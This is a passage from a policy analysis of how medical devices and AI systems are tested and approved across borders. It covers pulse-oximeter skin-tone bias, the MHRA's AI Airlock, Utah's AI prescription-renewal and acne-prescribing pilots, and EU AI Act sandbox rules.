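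In January 2025, the FDA's draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* recommended testing the devices on at least 150 participants instead of ten. At least a quarter would come from the darkest of three bands of skin tone, raising the minimum number of dark-skinned participants from two to 38. Researchers would measure skin colour with an instrument as well as matching it to a chart, and manufacturers would have to compare the device's errors across skin tones.

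FDA guidance doesn't legally bind manufacturers, and improving the tests for new models doesn't remove older models from hospital wards. Many years after the American standard has improved, a British hospital may therefore still be using a device whose approval was based on tests of ten volunteers.

### Why a second approval would not have helped

Suppose Britain's planned reliance route had existed in 2015, and an American company had used it to sell a new oximeter. The approved body would have seen a valid 510(k) clearance and a sound quality management system. American hospitals would probably have reported few complaints, because nurses had no reason to doubt a reading of 94% unless somebody took a blood sample. Every document could have been accurate, and the approved body would have issued the certificate.

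A check for equivalence would also have missed the fault. If the older oximeter read three points too high in dark-skinned patients and the new one did the same, the two were equivalent. The stricter British test of "entire equivalence" would only have confirmed that the new device had the same error as the old one.

Even a full British assessment would probably have missed the problem. The international standard for oximeters called for a similar study in a small group of healthy volunteers and allowed an overall error of up to four points, slightly more than the FDA did. A British assessor following that standard would have obtained the same kind of average from the same kind of group. European assessors had approved many oximeters separately from the FDA without exposing the problem.

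The usual argument against relying on another country's approval, that two checks are safer than one, holds only to the extent that the two regulators miss different faults. If each catches 80% of faults and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 4%. But if both use the same test, they miss the same faults, and together they still miss 20%. Duplicating the FDA's work on oximeters would have cost money and added almost no safety.

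This is a reason for a second regulator to ask different questions, and relying on the first approval could free up staff to do so. For the oximeter, the second regulator could usefully have asked for errors by skin tone, then for a local comparison if the manufacturer had tested too few dark-skinned volunteers. (Drug regulators sometimes ask for a similar comparison, called a bridging study, before they accept foreign trial results.) The comparison could have been small. If the true rates were the 11.7% and 3.6% found in Michigan, about 165 patients in each group would have given an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each patient would have needed an oximeter reading of 92–96% and a blood test taken at nearly the same time. A few large London hospitals could probably have found enough such patients in their existing records.

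## Medical AI sandboxes in Britain and Utah

Regulators in Europe and America missed the oximeter's fault because they used the same kind of test. In April 2024 the MHRA, Britain's medical regulator, opened a sandbox called the AI Airlock to find out where its own tests and rules fall short for medical AI. A sandbox in Utah lets AI systems renew prescriptions and, since October 2026, issue new ones for acne. A company leaves the Airlock with a published account of its tests but no permission to sell anything, while Utah lets a company treat patients before most of the evidence has been collected.

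### Choosing products for the Airlock

To enter the Airlock's pilot, a company needed a new product that could benefit patients and the health service and that raised a regulatory problem ready for testing. The MHRA stated that selection was not a regulatory approval. The pilot began with five technologies, but MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort* records that Lenus Health withdrew its system for predicting risk in people with chronic lung disease. Another product used a language model to suggest treatments from verified medical sources, and gave no answer if it found too little information. According to Digital Health's *MHRA secures £3.6m to expand AI regulatory sandbox*, one lesson of the pilot was the need to monitor products after release, both for changes in performance and for users who rely on them too much.

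The second phase ran from April 2025 to May 2026. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes 51 applications, about two thirds of them for prototypes or products at the pre-clinical stage. After interviews, the programme's board chose seven that would let the MHRA study the same few regulatory problems from different angles. Their selection is therefore not evidence that they were the safest or most accurate products.

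| Product | What it does | Main question | How the Airlock examined it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Drafts notes from recorded consultations | When does it begin to influence diagnosis? | Data and workshop |
| Safe Summarisation | Summarises hospital stays at discharge | How should its makers monitor and update it? | Data and workshop |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Reads tissue slides for cancer | Which measures of accuracy suit it? | Data and workshop |
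| Octopath | Reads tissue slides for cancer | How should its makers test and retrain it? | Workshop |
| Nu & Aegis | Supports people losing weight | When does a wellness app become a medical device? | Workshop |
| Eye2Gene | Detects genetic eye disease | How can anyone monitor it when patients are so few? | Workshop |
| DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions by cancer risk | Does it work equally well on all skin tones? | Workshop |

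Four of the seven products were examined only in a workshop, where doctors, regulators and engineers discussed invented scenarios. The other three were also tested on data over about five months. The Airlock calls some of this "real-world" testing, but the product runs apart from patient care and can't affect anyone's treatment. The Airlock differs from most sandboxes in this respect.

The companies ran the tests and analysed the results themselves. The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) describes the results as only a snapshot of the work each company must do to validate its product.

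### A note-taker in simulation and in the clinic

The clearest figures come from TORTUS, software that transcribes a consultation and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a clinical note for the clinician to check. Language models sometimes add things nobody mentioned. In one test, the note recorded that the patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, though nothing in the transcript supported this. A doctor who trusted the note might have stopped considering an asbestos-related disease.

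The company counted how many notes contained at least one unsupported statement that could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. It called this drift, because such a statement takes the software beyond its purpose of writing down what happened. TORTUS has two safeguards. "The Shell" looks for unsupported statements and removes or corrects them. The "Context Guardrail" blocks typed instructions that are outside the software's job, such as a request to add a likely diagnosis. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) gives these results:

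| Notes with drift | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| The Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The two safeguards together cut drift by about four fifths in simulation but by half in real consultations, which left twice as many faulty notes as a buyer would have expected from the simulation. The researchers had put a risky instruction in every simulated consultation, so the guardrail always had something to block. Real clinicians rarely type such instructions, and in their consultations the guardrail had no statistically significant effect on how much of each note had drifted.

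Too many of the simulated patients also had infections, while real patients more often had heart or mental health problems. Actors reading a case study probably interrupt each other less than a real parent and child do.

Most of this would not have shown up in a single accuracy score. With both safeguards on, the transcript or the clinician's own typed context supported 99.8% of the text in simulated notes and 98.9% in real ones. That gap of 0.9 percentage points adds up over a whole note. If a note contains 30 separate pieces of text and errors fall at random, about 6% of the simulated notes would contain at least one error, compared with 28% of the real ones.

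Another language model classified which statements were drift, so the absolute percentages are uncertain. Work on Safe Summarisation confirmed that a language model shouldn't be the only check on another's output. The comparison between simulated and real consultations is more reliable because the same model classified statements in both.

### Sites, tired reviewers and updates

The two slide-reading products raised a problem similar to that of the Scottish mammograms. Laboratories stain tissue differently and use different scanners, which can change what the AI detects. Octopath had a sensitivity of about 91%, but this varied noticeably from week to week, which participants attributed to changes in the patients. The MHRA concludes that even a good national set of test slides may not replace testing at the hospital that will use the product. Its programme report gives few figures for individual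 hospitals, so this conclusion depends more on expert opinion than on measurement. The sepsis and mammography studies provide much better evidence for it.

Workshop participants also expected clinicians to check a product's output less carefully once it had been right many times. Suppose a doctor catches 80% of a note-taker's errors in her first month and 40% a year later. Three times as many errors then get into patients' records, even if the software hasn't changed. The MHRA suggests tracking how long users spend on each review and how much they edit. Both are easy to collect, though a short review can also mean the note was good.

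Updates were the third problem. Safe Summarisation describes a predetermined change control plan in which the measures used for routine monitoring, such as the rate of invented content, also determine whether an update can go ahead. Britain's draft device regulations provide for such plans, but only for products that an approved body oversees. TORTUS is in the lowest risk class, and its maker certified it without an approved body, so the provision wouldn't cover it.

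### What a company can show another regulator

The Airlock doesn't grant approvals, but a company can show its case study to regulators elsewhere. The case study is in some ways more informative than the standing a fintech gets from the FCA, because the method and the unflattering numbers are public. But it is the company's own report, and the MHRA states that it isn't the agency's policy position. A Canadian regulator who treated TORTUS's results as a British finding of safety would repeat the mistake of those who took Upstart's letter for an endorsement.

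The test method would transfer to a new site better than the results. TORTUS built a system that reruns live consultations with different safeguards switched on, without storing patient data or changing the note the doctor sees. A hospital in Toronto could ask for the same test on its own consultations and compare the result with the British figure of 20%.

### How Utah relaxes a rule for one company

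Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in May 2024 and gave it the power to make "regulatory mitigation" agreements. An agreement temporarily changes how a state rule applies to one company's product, or sets the rule aside. The agency that regulates the activity, usually the state's Division of Professional Licensing, also has to sign. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the first term can last up to 12 months, with at most two extensions of 12 months each, and the office can end an agreement at any time.

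The same page states that taking part "is not an endorsement or approval from the state". Taking part still works as a sandbox approval because it lets the company do something in Utah that it otherwise couldn't. The office publishes the signed agreements, including the list of permitted drugs, so outsiders can read the conditions.

Utah can relax only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), asks whether a prescribing AI is a medical device that needs FDA clearance, and whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed human prescribe. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. As with Upstart, the company's position therefore depends partly on a federal agency's choice not to act, which the agency could reverse.

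### Doctronic's renewals

The first prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, started in January 2026. Its AI handles requests for 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. Each of Utah's renewal pilots has its own list of roughly 20 to 200 permitted drugs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and no list includes controlled substances such as opioids. The AI can't start a drug or change a dose. In the first phase, a physician has to authorise every renewal. In later phases, the AI can send renewals straight to the pharmacy.

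At the launch, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician, as TechTarget reports. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. This is lower than the 99% claimed at launch, though it measures a different task. At these rates, physicians would dispute a recommended renewal in about 65 of every 1,000 requests. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, but the state has started an independent review.

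Whether 91% is good depends on how often doctors agree with each other. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that they do so at about the same rate and describes the system as generally overcautious. If so, much of the disagreement may involve cases on which two competent doctors could differ. But Utah has required more of other companies. Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric prescriptions, must reach over 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and over 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. If doctors agree with each other only nine times in ten, an AI could reach 99% mainly because reviewers had stopped looking closely.

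Agreement is also weak evidence of what happened to the patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months after launch, reports that there were no serious safety incidents and that disagreements carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. It also reports that outside testers who tried to abuse the system found possible weaknesses. The office had no robust evidence of benefit at that point because it had postponed most of those measurements to later phases.

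One contract change especially relevant to portable approvals concerns when Doctronic can leave the first phase. Originally, it could do so after 250 prescriptions in total. If 220 of those had been for blood pressure tablets, the AI might have gained more freedom with thyroid drugs and antidepressants after no more than 30 prescriptions for them combined. The revised terms require 250 prescriptions for each group of medications, and the office still has to approve the move. The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

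### The doctors' objections

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce responded a day later in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and the pilot continued.

The American College of Physicians objects to treating renewals as routine, because a doctor handling a request for more tablets may notice a side effect, a missed blood test or a worsening illness. The college recognises that physicians were reviewing every renewal in the current phase, so it objects mainly to what comes next. Drug Topics (2026) gives a pharmacist's version of the argument, which is that a pharmacist can take a blood pressure reading when a patient asks for more lisinopril, a blood pressure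 drug, but the AI can't.

Utah's main reply is that doctors also renew prescriptions with incomplete information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes this comparison in discussing whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's existing health records. The comparison is fair but doesn't fully answer the college, because a family doctor who renews a prescription in a hurry may still remember that the patient looked unwell at an earlier visit.

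According to its slides, the state tightened requirements on health records and continuity of care, added outside checks of the company's data, and clarified the terms on liability. The board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the office, and the state has asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* cites an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* that found that Utah had meaningful guardrails but limited evidence from before the launch and unresolved questions about accountability.

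### Nolla's new prescriptions

Nolla Health's pilot goes further, because its AI decides on a first treatment. The pilot began in October 2026 and is due to end on 5 October 2027. Adults with mild or moderate acne submit pictures of their face and answer questions, and the AI chooses from a short list of creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe tablets. The system should turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

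Supervision decreases in three stages, but the published accounts of them differ.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | State's FAQ page |
|---|---|---|
| First | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
| Second | Physicians review prescriptions daily after issue, for 500 patients | Physicians review prescriptions weekly after issue |
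| Third | Physicians review a sample weekly | Physicians review at least 10% monthly |

The state says a company can apply for the second stage only after its system has agreed with physicians at least 95% of the time and missed no exclusions across hundreds of cases. According to Nolla's own figure, clinicians have already agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations.

Reducing supervision in stages makes sense, because physicians' time is expensive and the early cases should reveal the most common mistakes. But it also makes rare mistakes harder to find just as the number of patients grows. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five contain a serious error. Physicians who check every prescription see all five, but if they check a random 10%, they have only a 41% chance of seeing even one. Patients' complaints can reveal some errors outside the sample, though a patient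 whose rash slowly gets worse may cancel the subscription without complaining. Any severe adverse event should return the system to full physician review.

Starting with acne creams is cautious, since most mistakes would be mild and reversible. For the same reason, a year of good results from Nolla would be weak evidence that an AI can safely prescribe heart drugs.

### Across the state line

The law firm Hooper Lundy names Arizona, Delaware and Texas as other states with active sandbox programmes. It isn't clear whether any state has accepted or copied one of Utah's medical approvals. Utah's agreements give a company no rights elsewhere, and another state would need its own legal power to waive its rules. Even human doctors generally need a licence from each state where they treat patients. Most states have joined a compact that speeds up the paperwork, but doctors still need a separate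 licence from each state.

Doctronic's patients in another state would probably be older, because Utah has the youngest population of any state. Older people tend to take more drugs that can interact. If physicians dispute Doctronic's recommendations more often for older patients, a state with more of them should expect a dispute rate above the pilot's 9%. The state could estimate that rate by reweighting Utah's results by age, but Utah planned to collect results for specific patient groups only as the pilot progressed.

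For Nolla, skin colour matters more. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, and acne more often leaves dark marks on it, so the diagnosis and the best treatment can differ. Fewer than 2% of Utah's residents are Black, compared with about a third of Georgia's. If Nolla's users reflect Utah's population, its first 500 patients will include fewer than ten Black people, and Georgia would learn almost nothing from them about how the AI treats Black patients. DeepX AI raised a similar problem in the Airlock. British data on darker skin was scarce, and participants discussed whether foreign data could fill the gap.

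Some of Utah's protections would also not apply in the new state unless it wrote them into its own agreement. Utah's terms require a licensed physician's name on every prescription, and the company must carry insurance against harm from the AI or set money aside for it. Pharmacists can also send a doubtful renewal back to a physician at the company. A pharmacist in another state might not know about that option, or might refuse the prescription because local law doesn't clearly allow it.

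Follow-up care could be the hardest part to reproduce elsewhere. Doctronic's patients can renew a drug only a limited number of times before they must see a clinician licensed in Utah, in person or by video. That limit is a good safeguard where appointments are easy to get, but if the wait is four months, patients may run out of tablets before they are seen, and the company will have a reason to ask for a looser limit.

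Another state could use Utah's revision of the Doctronic contract as a model when the system is deployed there. If 250 renewals of one group of drugs don't justify less supervision of renewals for another group, then renewals in Utah don't obviously justify less supervision in Florida. Florida could start again at the first phase. This would require several months of physicians' time from the company, but much less than a new trial would.

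### Evidence first or permission first

Patients face no risk during Airlock testing because the products don't affect their care. But for the same reason, the tests can't show whether people answer an app's questions about their drinking honestly, or whether they see a doctor when the app tells them to. Utah's pilots can show this because they involve real patients and the AI's decisions affect their care.

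Incentives differ too. A company in the Airlock gains no permission by reporting good numbers, which may be one reason TORTUS could publish its finding that a fifth of its notes drifted even with both safeguards on. In Utah, a high rate of agreement with physicians leads to lighter supervision and lower costs, and Doctronic's own physicians supplied its first figures. The state's independent review is therefore important, and another state would do well to wait for it.

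Doctronic's pilot was more cautious in its first phase than its publicity suggested, because a physician authorised every renewal. The AI only advised, and the state collected a record of each disagreement between the AI and the physician. A second state could ask for that record, sorted by drug and age, and use it to decide which of its own patients need the closest checks.

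## Whether an EU sandbox result counts in other member states

No other American state has to consider a sandbox result from Utah. In the European Union, however, the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, gives a sandbox result some legal weight outside the country that ran the test, though it doesn't turn that result into permission to sell. Many of the sandboxes the Act requires are new or still far from opening, so the legal texts are a better guide than any record of what happened to the products tested.

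### From plan to exit report

*Article 57* of the Act sets out the stages of a sandbox. The company and the authority first agree on a sandbox plan covering its objectives, conditions, timetable and methods. If the company wants to test its system in real-world conditions, the plan must also state where, on whom and for how long. The authority then supervises the work and gives advice. It can suspend the test if it finds a significant risk and no effective way to reduce it.

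The authority gives the company, on request, written proof of what it successfully did in the sandbox. The company can also leave with an exit report that describes the activities, results and lessons.

Both documents matter most for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for hiring staff and for sorting emergency patients. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, either the company or a notified body, depending on the system, must check that it meets the Act's requirements. This check is called conformity assessment, and notified bodies are the EU counterpart of Britain's approved bodies. After sale, national market surveillance authorities monitor products and enforce the rules. Article 57 requires notified bodies and market surveillance authorities to take the sandbox documents "positively into account", to speed up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent".

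That wording leaves them a lot of room. A notified body would probably break the rule if it made a company repeat work already described in an exit report and gave no reason, but not if it read the report, noticed that only 12 of the people tested were over 60 and asked for more data. The word "positively" is awkward because an exit report can contain bad news. The sensible reading is that the documents count as evidence of whatever they show, including faults.

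The European Commission's December 2025 draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), would give the authority two months after the project ends to deliver the exit report. It also lists the minimum contents of each document.

| Minimum contents in the draft | Written proof | Exit report |
|---|---|---|
| Types of activity carried out, and the sector | Yes | Yes |
| Legal requirements examined | Yes | Yes |
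| Whether the company completed the project | Yes | Yes |
| Regulatory problems and how they were resolved | No | Yes |
| Serious incidents, if any | No | Yes |
| Lessons for similar cases | No | Yes |

Neither list includes the number of people in the test, their ages or backgrounds, the error rate for each group, or the software version. Article 57 requires the exit report to cover results, so a conscientious authority would include some of this. But even if a report contained everything on the draft's list, a foreign reader might still be unable to work out how the system would perform on a different population.

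Under the draft, the sandbox authority would have to give further information on request to a market surveillance authority investigating a product after sale. A notified body, which makes its decision before sale, would have no such right and would have to ask the company. An employer or hospital may be in an even weaker position, because the full exit report becomes public only with the company's agreement.

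### Why neither document is a declaration of conformity

In a declaration of conformity, a company states that its high-risk system meets the Act's requirements and, by signing, takes responsibility for that claim. Under the draft regulation, neither the written proof nor the exit report has the same status or legal effect as this declaration. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the regulation, add that leaving a sandbox creates no presumption of conformity and is not an approval to put the system on the market.

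There are good reasons for this. A sandbox project may examine only one or two of the Act's requirements, so a company could spend six months settling how to handle personal data and never measure the system's accuracy. The system may also be unfinished, since the draft allows for products at different levels of maturity, and the company can keep changing it after the test. And an authority that has spent months advising a company is badly placed to certify the product it helped to shape. American regulators had to explain afterwards that their letter to Upstart wasn't an endorsement, while the Commission plans to say in advance that a sandbox result isn't one.

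### What the other countries have to recognise

Article 58 of the Act requires the Commission to write rules ensuring that participation in a member state's sandbox is "mutually and uniformly recognised and carries the same legal effects across the Union". This falls short of full mutual recognition because it applies to participation, which has modest legal effects.

One effect is the duty to take the documents positively into account. Another is protection from fines. A company that keeps to its plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined for breaking the AI Act, although it must still compensate anyone it harms. So if a Spanish company shows its exit report to a German authority, the authority has to treat it like a German report. In practice this is compulsory reliance, because the authority must read the report and give it fair weight, although it can then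 disagree with it.

The draft regulation's recitals go a little further and twice mention mutual recognition of "the results". Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but don't themselves create duties, and none of the draft's ten articles repeats the phrase. Even if a court read the recitals generously, an error rate measured in Spain would still reflect how the system performed on the people tested there.

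As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the Commission has adopted the regulation. According to EPRS (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the Commission published the draft in December 2025 and asked for feedback by January. The European Data Protection Supervisor issued formal comments on 6 March (EDPS, 2026). In July the EU amended the AI Act, and the draft no longer matches it. The draft's deadline for national sandboxes has since moved by a year, and the draft doesn't apply to a new type of sandbox at EU level. Article 58 now also requires detailed rules on governance, including the role of data protection authorities.

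The duty to take exit reports positively into account comes from Article 57 and doesn't depend on the new regulation. Mutual recognition does, because Article 58 only sets out what the Commission's rules must achieve. Until the Commission adopts those rules, national authorities have no common minimum contents for an exit report, and companies have no mutual recognition rules to rely on.

### Data that fit the place of use

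The Act deals with distribution shift in a separate set of rules, which apply to high-risk systems whether or not they have been near a sandbox. Under Article 10(4), the data used to train, validate and test such a system must take account of the particular setting in which people will use it, as far as the system's purpose requires. The Act names four aspects of a setting, and each could trip up a hiring tool:

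- **Geographical:** applicants in the new country come from a different school system.
- **Contextual:** a recession begins, and each vacancy draws 200 applicants instead of 20.
- **Behavioural:** applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots, so good prose no longer says much about the writer.
- **Functional:** an employer takes a tool built to rank engineers and uses it to rank nurses.

These aspects don't correspond one-to-one with the statistical kinds of shift. For example, a new school system changes which CVs the tool receives (covariate shift) and may also change how well a given CV predicts success in the job (concept shift).

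Under Article 42(1), if a company has trained and tested its system on data that reflect the intended setting, the law presumes that the system complies with Article 10(4). An authority that disagrees has to explain why. The presumption covers only Article 10(4), so the system could still break other parts of the Act by being too inaccurate or by discriminating.

It is also unclear what it takes for data to "reflect" a setting. A company might collect 10,000 German CVs without knowing how well the people they describe did in their jobs. Those CVs reflect the German inputs but, like the unlabelled scans discussed at the start, can't rule out concept shift. An authority would be right to ask for at least a sample with known outcomes.

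The company decides the intended setting. A company with only Spanish data can write "for recruitment in Spain" in its instructions and comply without any German CVs. If it writes "for recruitment in the European Union", it needs data that covers that wider setting. The broader wording is better for sales, so a foreign buyer has good reason to compare the setting named in the instructions with the list of places the data came from.

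### A Spanish hiring tool in Germany

Suppose a Spanish company has built software that screens job applicants, and tests it in a Spanish sandbox on 1,000 people, 200 of whom are suitable for the job. Of the suitable applicants, 180 have a degree and 20 have a vocational qualification. The software wrongly rejects 18 of those with a degree (10%) and 8 of those with a vocational qualification (40%). The exit report gives the error rate as 13%, or 26 of the 200.

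In Germany, many more people qualify through apprenticeships. If they make up half of the suitable applicants and each group's error rate stays the same, the software will wrongly reject 25% of all suitable applicants. This forecast is uncertain because the 40% comes from only 20 people. Their true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%, which puts the German total between 15% and 35%. The forecast also assumes that a German apprenticeship and a Spanish vocational course are equivalent evidence about an applicant, and a German employer might reasonably disagree.

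German officials may never look at any of this before the software goes on sale. The Act lets companies assess their own hiring tools, without a notified body. A single declaration of conformity, with its CE mark, is then valid across the EU, so Germany has no separate approval to grant or refuse. The exit report would probably come up only if rejected applicants complained and the German market surveillance authority opened a case.

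| From the Spanish test or assessment | Does it carry over to Germany? |
|---|---|
| Written proof and exit report | Yes, as evidence that authorities must consider |
| Declaration of conformity and CE mark | Yes, provided the company's assessment covered use in Germany |
| Protection from fines | For conduct in the sandbox; probably not for later sales |
| Evidence that the data fit the setting | Not without data that reflect German applicants |
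| Advice on Spanish employment law | No |
| The employer's own duties, such as human oversight | No, each employer has to meet them |

The draft regulation makes companies responsible for complying with any EU law that the sandbox didn't supervise, and they must also comply with national law. German works councils, for instance, have a legal say in an employer's guidelines for selecting staff, including guidelines drawn up with the help of AI, and a Spanish authority has no reason to examine whether a company follows that rule.

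To find out whether the software disadvantages an ethnic minority in Germany, somebody needs to know which applicants belong to it, and data protection law normally restricts the use of such information. The makers of high-risk systems could already use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, where this was strictly necessary and under safeguards. The amending law of July 2026 extends this exception to organisations that use the systems, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The German employer could therefore check the results for itself.

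Software that sorts emergency patients would usually get more scrutiny if it is also a medical device, because a notified body would normally examine it before sale. That body doesn't have to be German, and its certificate is valid throughout the EU. Suppose 10% of the patients in the Spanish test needed immediate treatment and the software recognised 90% of them, so it missed 10 in every 1,000 patients. In a German hospital where family doctors have already dealt with the mild cases, perhaps 20% of arrivals need immediate treatment. With the same sensitivity, the software would miss 20 in every 1,000, and the department may need more staff to catch them. If a notified body asked which hospitals the company planned to sell to, it could demand data from hospitals like this one.

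But the legal basis for that demand may change. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements for regulated products if the law for that type of product already gives equivalent protection.

### The timetable after the Omnibus

The Omnibus, which the Parliament and the Council signed on 8 July 2026, postponed much of the Act. According to its recitals, the reason was delays in producing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules.

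| New date | What happens | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Every member state must have an AI sandbox in operation, alone or with others | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 |

The Parliament's timeline, EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), which it updated in October 2026, likewise has the Act taking full effect in 2028.

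The new dates for hiring tools are uncomfortably close together. An authority may take three months to answer an application. If a sandbox opens on the last permitted day and a company applies that day, the answer could come on 2 November 2027. A six-month test would end in May 2028, and the exit report might arrive in July, seven months after the company had to comply with the rules it wanted help with. Companies in countries that open their sandboxes early will have an advantage, and those elsewhere will have a reason to apply abroad.

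The Omnibus also allows, but doesn't require, an EU-level sandbox run by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most general AI models. This sandbox would accept only systems that the AI Office supervises, which broadly means those whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model. If the Spanish company built its hiring tool on another company's language model, it would normally have to use a national sandbox. Small companies get priority access to the EU-level sandbox, but few of them train general-purpose models.

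The sentence on mutual recognition in Article 58 covers sandboxes that a member state or the European Data Protection Supervisor has set up, but it doesn't mention the AI Office. This could be an oversight, since it would be strange for a result from the AI Office, the EU's own supervisor, to carry less weight than one from a single country. The Commission could clarify this in the final regulation.

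### Choosing the easiest sandbox

In GFIN's cross-border tests, firms generally had to satisfy every regulator they applied to, and very few did. In the EU, one authority is enough, but this creates a risk of what lawyers call sandbox arbitrage. If every exit report carries the same weight, a company has a reason to apply wherever the authority is least demanding.

The draft regulation lets any provider apply to a sandbox outside its home country, including a provider from outside the EU if it pays a fee and appoints a representative. Article 58 provides for national authorities to have as much flexibility as possible in running their sandboxes. Article 57 also makes innovation and competitiveness official aims, so a government that wants to attract AI companies could be tempted to offer them an easy test.

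Suppose 100 companies each have a system to test, and 20 of the systems have a serious fault. A strict authority finds 16 of the faulty systems, and a lenient one finds six. If all the companies go to the strict authority, 84 get a clean report, and four of those systems (5%) are faulty. If they all go to the lenient authority, 94 get a clean report, and 14 of those systems (15%) are faulty. An official in another member state would see much the same form from either authority.

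The draft does little to stop a company that one sandbox has rejected or removed from applying to another. Its eligibility criteria don't exclude such a company or require it to disclose the rejection or removal. An authority that suspends a test has to inform the AI Office, but the draft doesn't require the AI Office to warn other authorities.

A company has little to gain from choosing a lenient authority's sandbox. An AI Act sandbox protects the company from fines but doesn't waive the Act's requirements, and the company remains liable for damage. A lenient authority therefore can't make an unlawful hiring tool lawful. Harmonised standards, which are official technical standards, will be a better route to a presumption of conformity once they are ready.

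The sandboxes may struggle to attract companies at all. To join, a company must show an unfinished product, and possibly trade secrets, to an authority that may later enforce the law against it. If the EU gave exit reports more legal force, more companies would apply, but a report from a lenient authority would also be more useful to them.

Based on the legal text alone, too few applicants seems the more likely problem. But customers and investors may not read the law, and a recruitment manager who sees "successfully completed an EU AI sandbox" in a brochure could easily take it for an endorsement. An easy test may therefore have considerably more commercial than legal value.

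Another reply is that common procedures will narrow the differences between countries. The draft sets shared criteria for eligibility and selection, and it requires authorities to take account of templates from the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit. EPRS notes that the Commission insists on consistent implementation. Templates would make exit reports easier to compare, but they can't ensure that two authorities look equally hard for faults. A well-completed form from a lenient authority may even be more misleading than a badly completed one.

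Each authority will also have to publish an annual report, or a summary of it, covering incidents and lessons. If one country recorded serious problems in 20% of its projects and another in 2%, the second might have a lenient sandbox or better applicants. To tell which, somebody would have to follow the products after sale and compare complaints, errors and enforcement cases by sandbox. The draft makes follow-up voluntary. It says follow-up may be used to judge whether participation was effective, to promote innovation and uptake, and to supply material for the annual report, but it doesn't mention harm to users. The follow-up of British fintechs also leaves out harm to users. CybeRights (2026), a policy note hosted by the University of Florence, argues that sandboxes will fulfil their promise only if authorities design them as "learning infrastructures", which would be hard without tracking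 how products perform after sale.

### Running the test in two countries

A joint sandbox would avoid much of the difficulty. The Act lets member states set one up together, and the draft regulation encourages them to do so through a framework agreement such as a memorandum of understanding. If Spain and Germany had shared a sandbox, the hiring tool could have screened 500 applicants in each country, and the problem with apprenticeships would probably have appeared during the test.

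But sharing a sandbox doesn't guarantee this. A member state can meet its obligation by joining an existing sandbox, provided this gives it equivalent "national coverage". The draft explains coverage in terms of whether companies can apply. A small country could therefore join its neighbour's sandbox and comply with the Act without any of its own residents taking part in a test.

On 4 December 2026, the member states agreed on a recommendation about regulatory sandboxes in general, based on a Commission proposal of 9 September. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the proposal as apparently modest and non-binding. According to Europalov, a Norwegian website that tracks EU legislation, the proposal was meant to create a common framework for areas that EU law doesn't yet cover. The AI Act's own provisions therefore still govern AI sandboxes, and the recommendation matters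 more for products such as new forms of transport or energy supply.

The recommendation does encourage cross-border sandboxes. According to The Brussels Times, the countries involved should agree on how to permit the experiment, how to divide responsibility between their authorities, and which legal and administrative arrangements apply. The recommendation also calls for procedures to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm. The reported points all concern tests that countries run together, and none covers accepting the result of a test that another country has already finished.

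Divissenko sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up, which could help build a shared European culture of innovation. Officials who regularly work together may well come to trust one another's tests, though they may also learn to doubt some of them. But a shared culture takes years to develop, and a recommendation can't force an authority to share its data.

The most useful part of the recommendation may be its guidance on collecting and analysing results, along with its encouragement of joint guidance on how to evaluate sandboxes. If that guidance led the Spanish authority to record errors separately for graduates and for people with vocational qualifications, a German official could work out the 25% in a few minutes, before any German applicant was turned down.

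## What conditions a portable approval should carry

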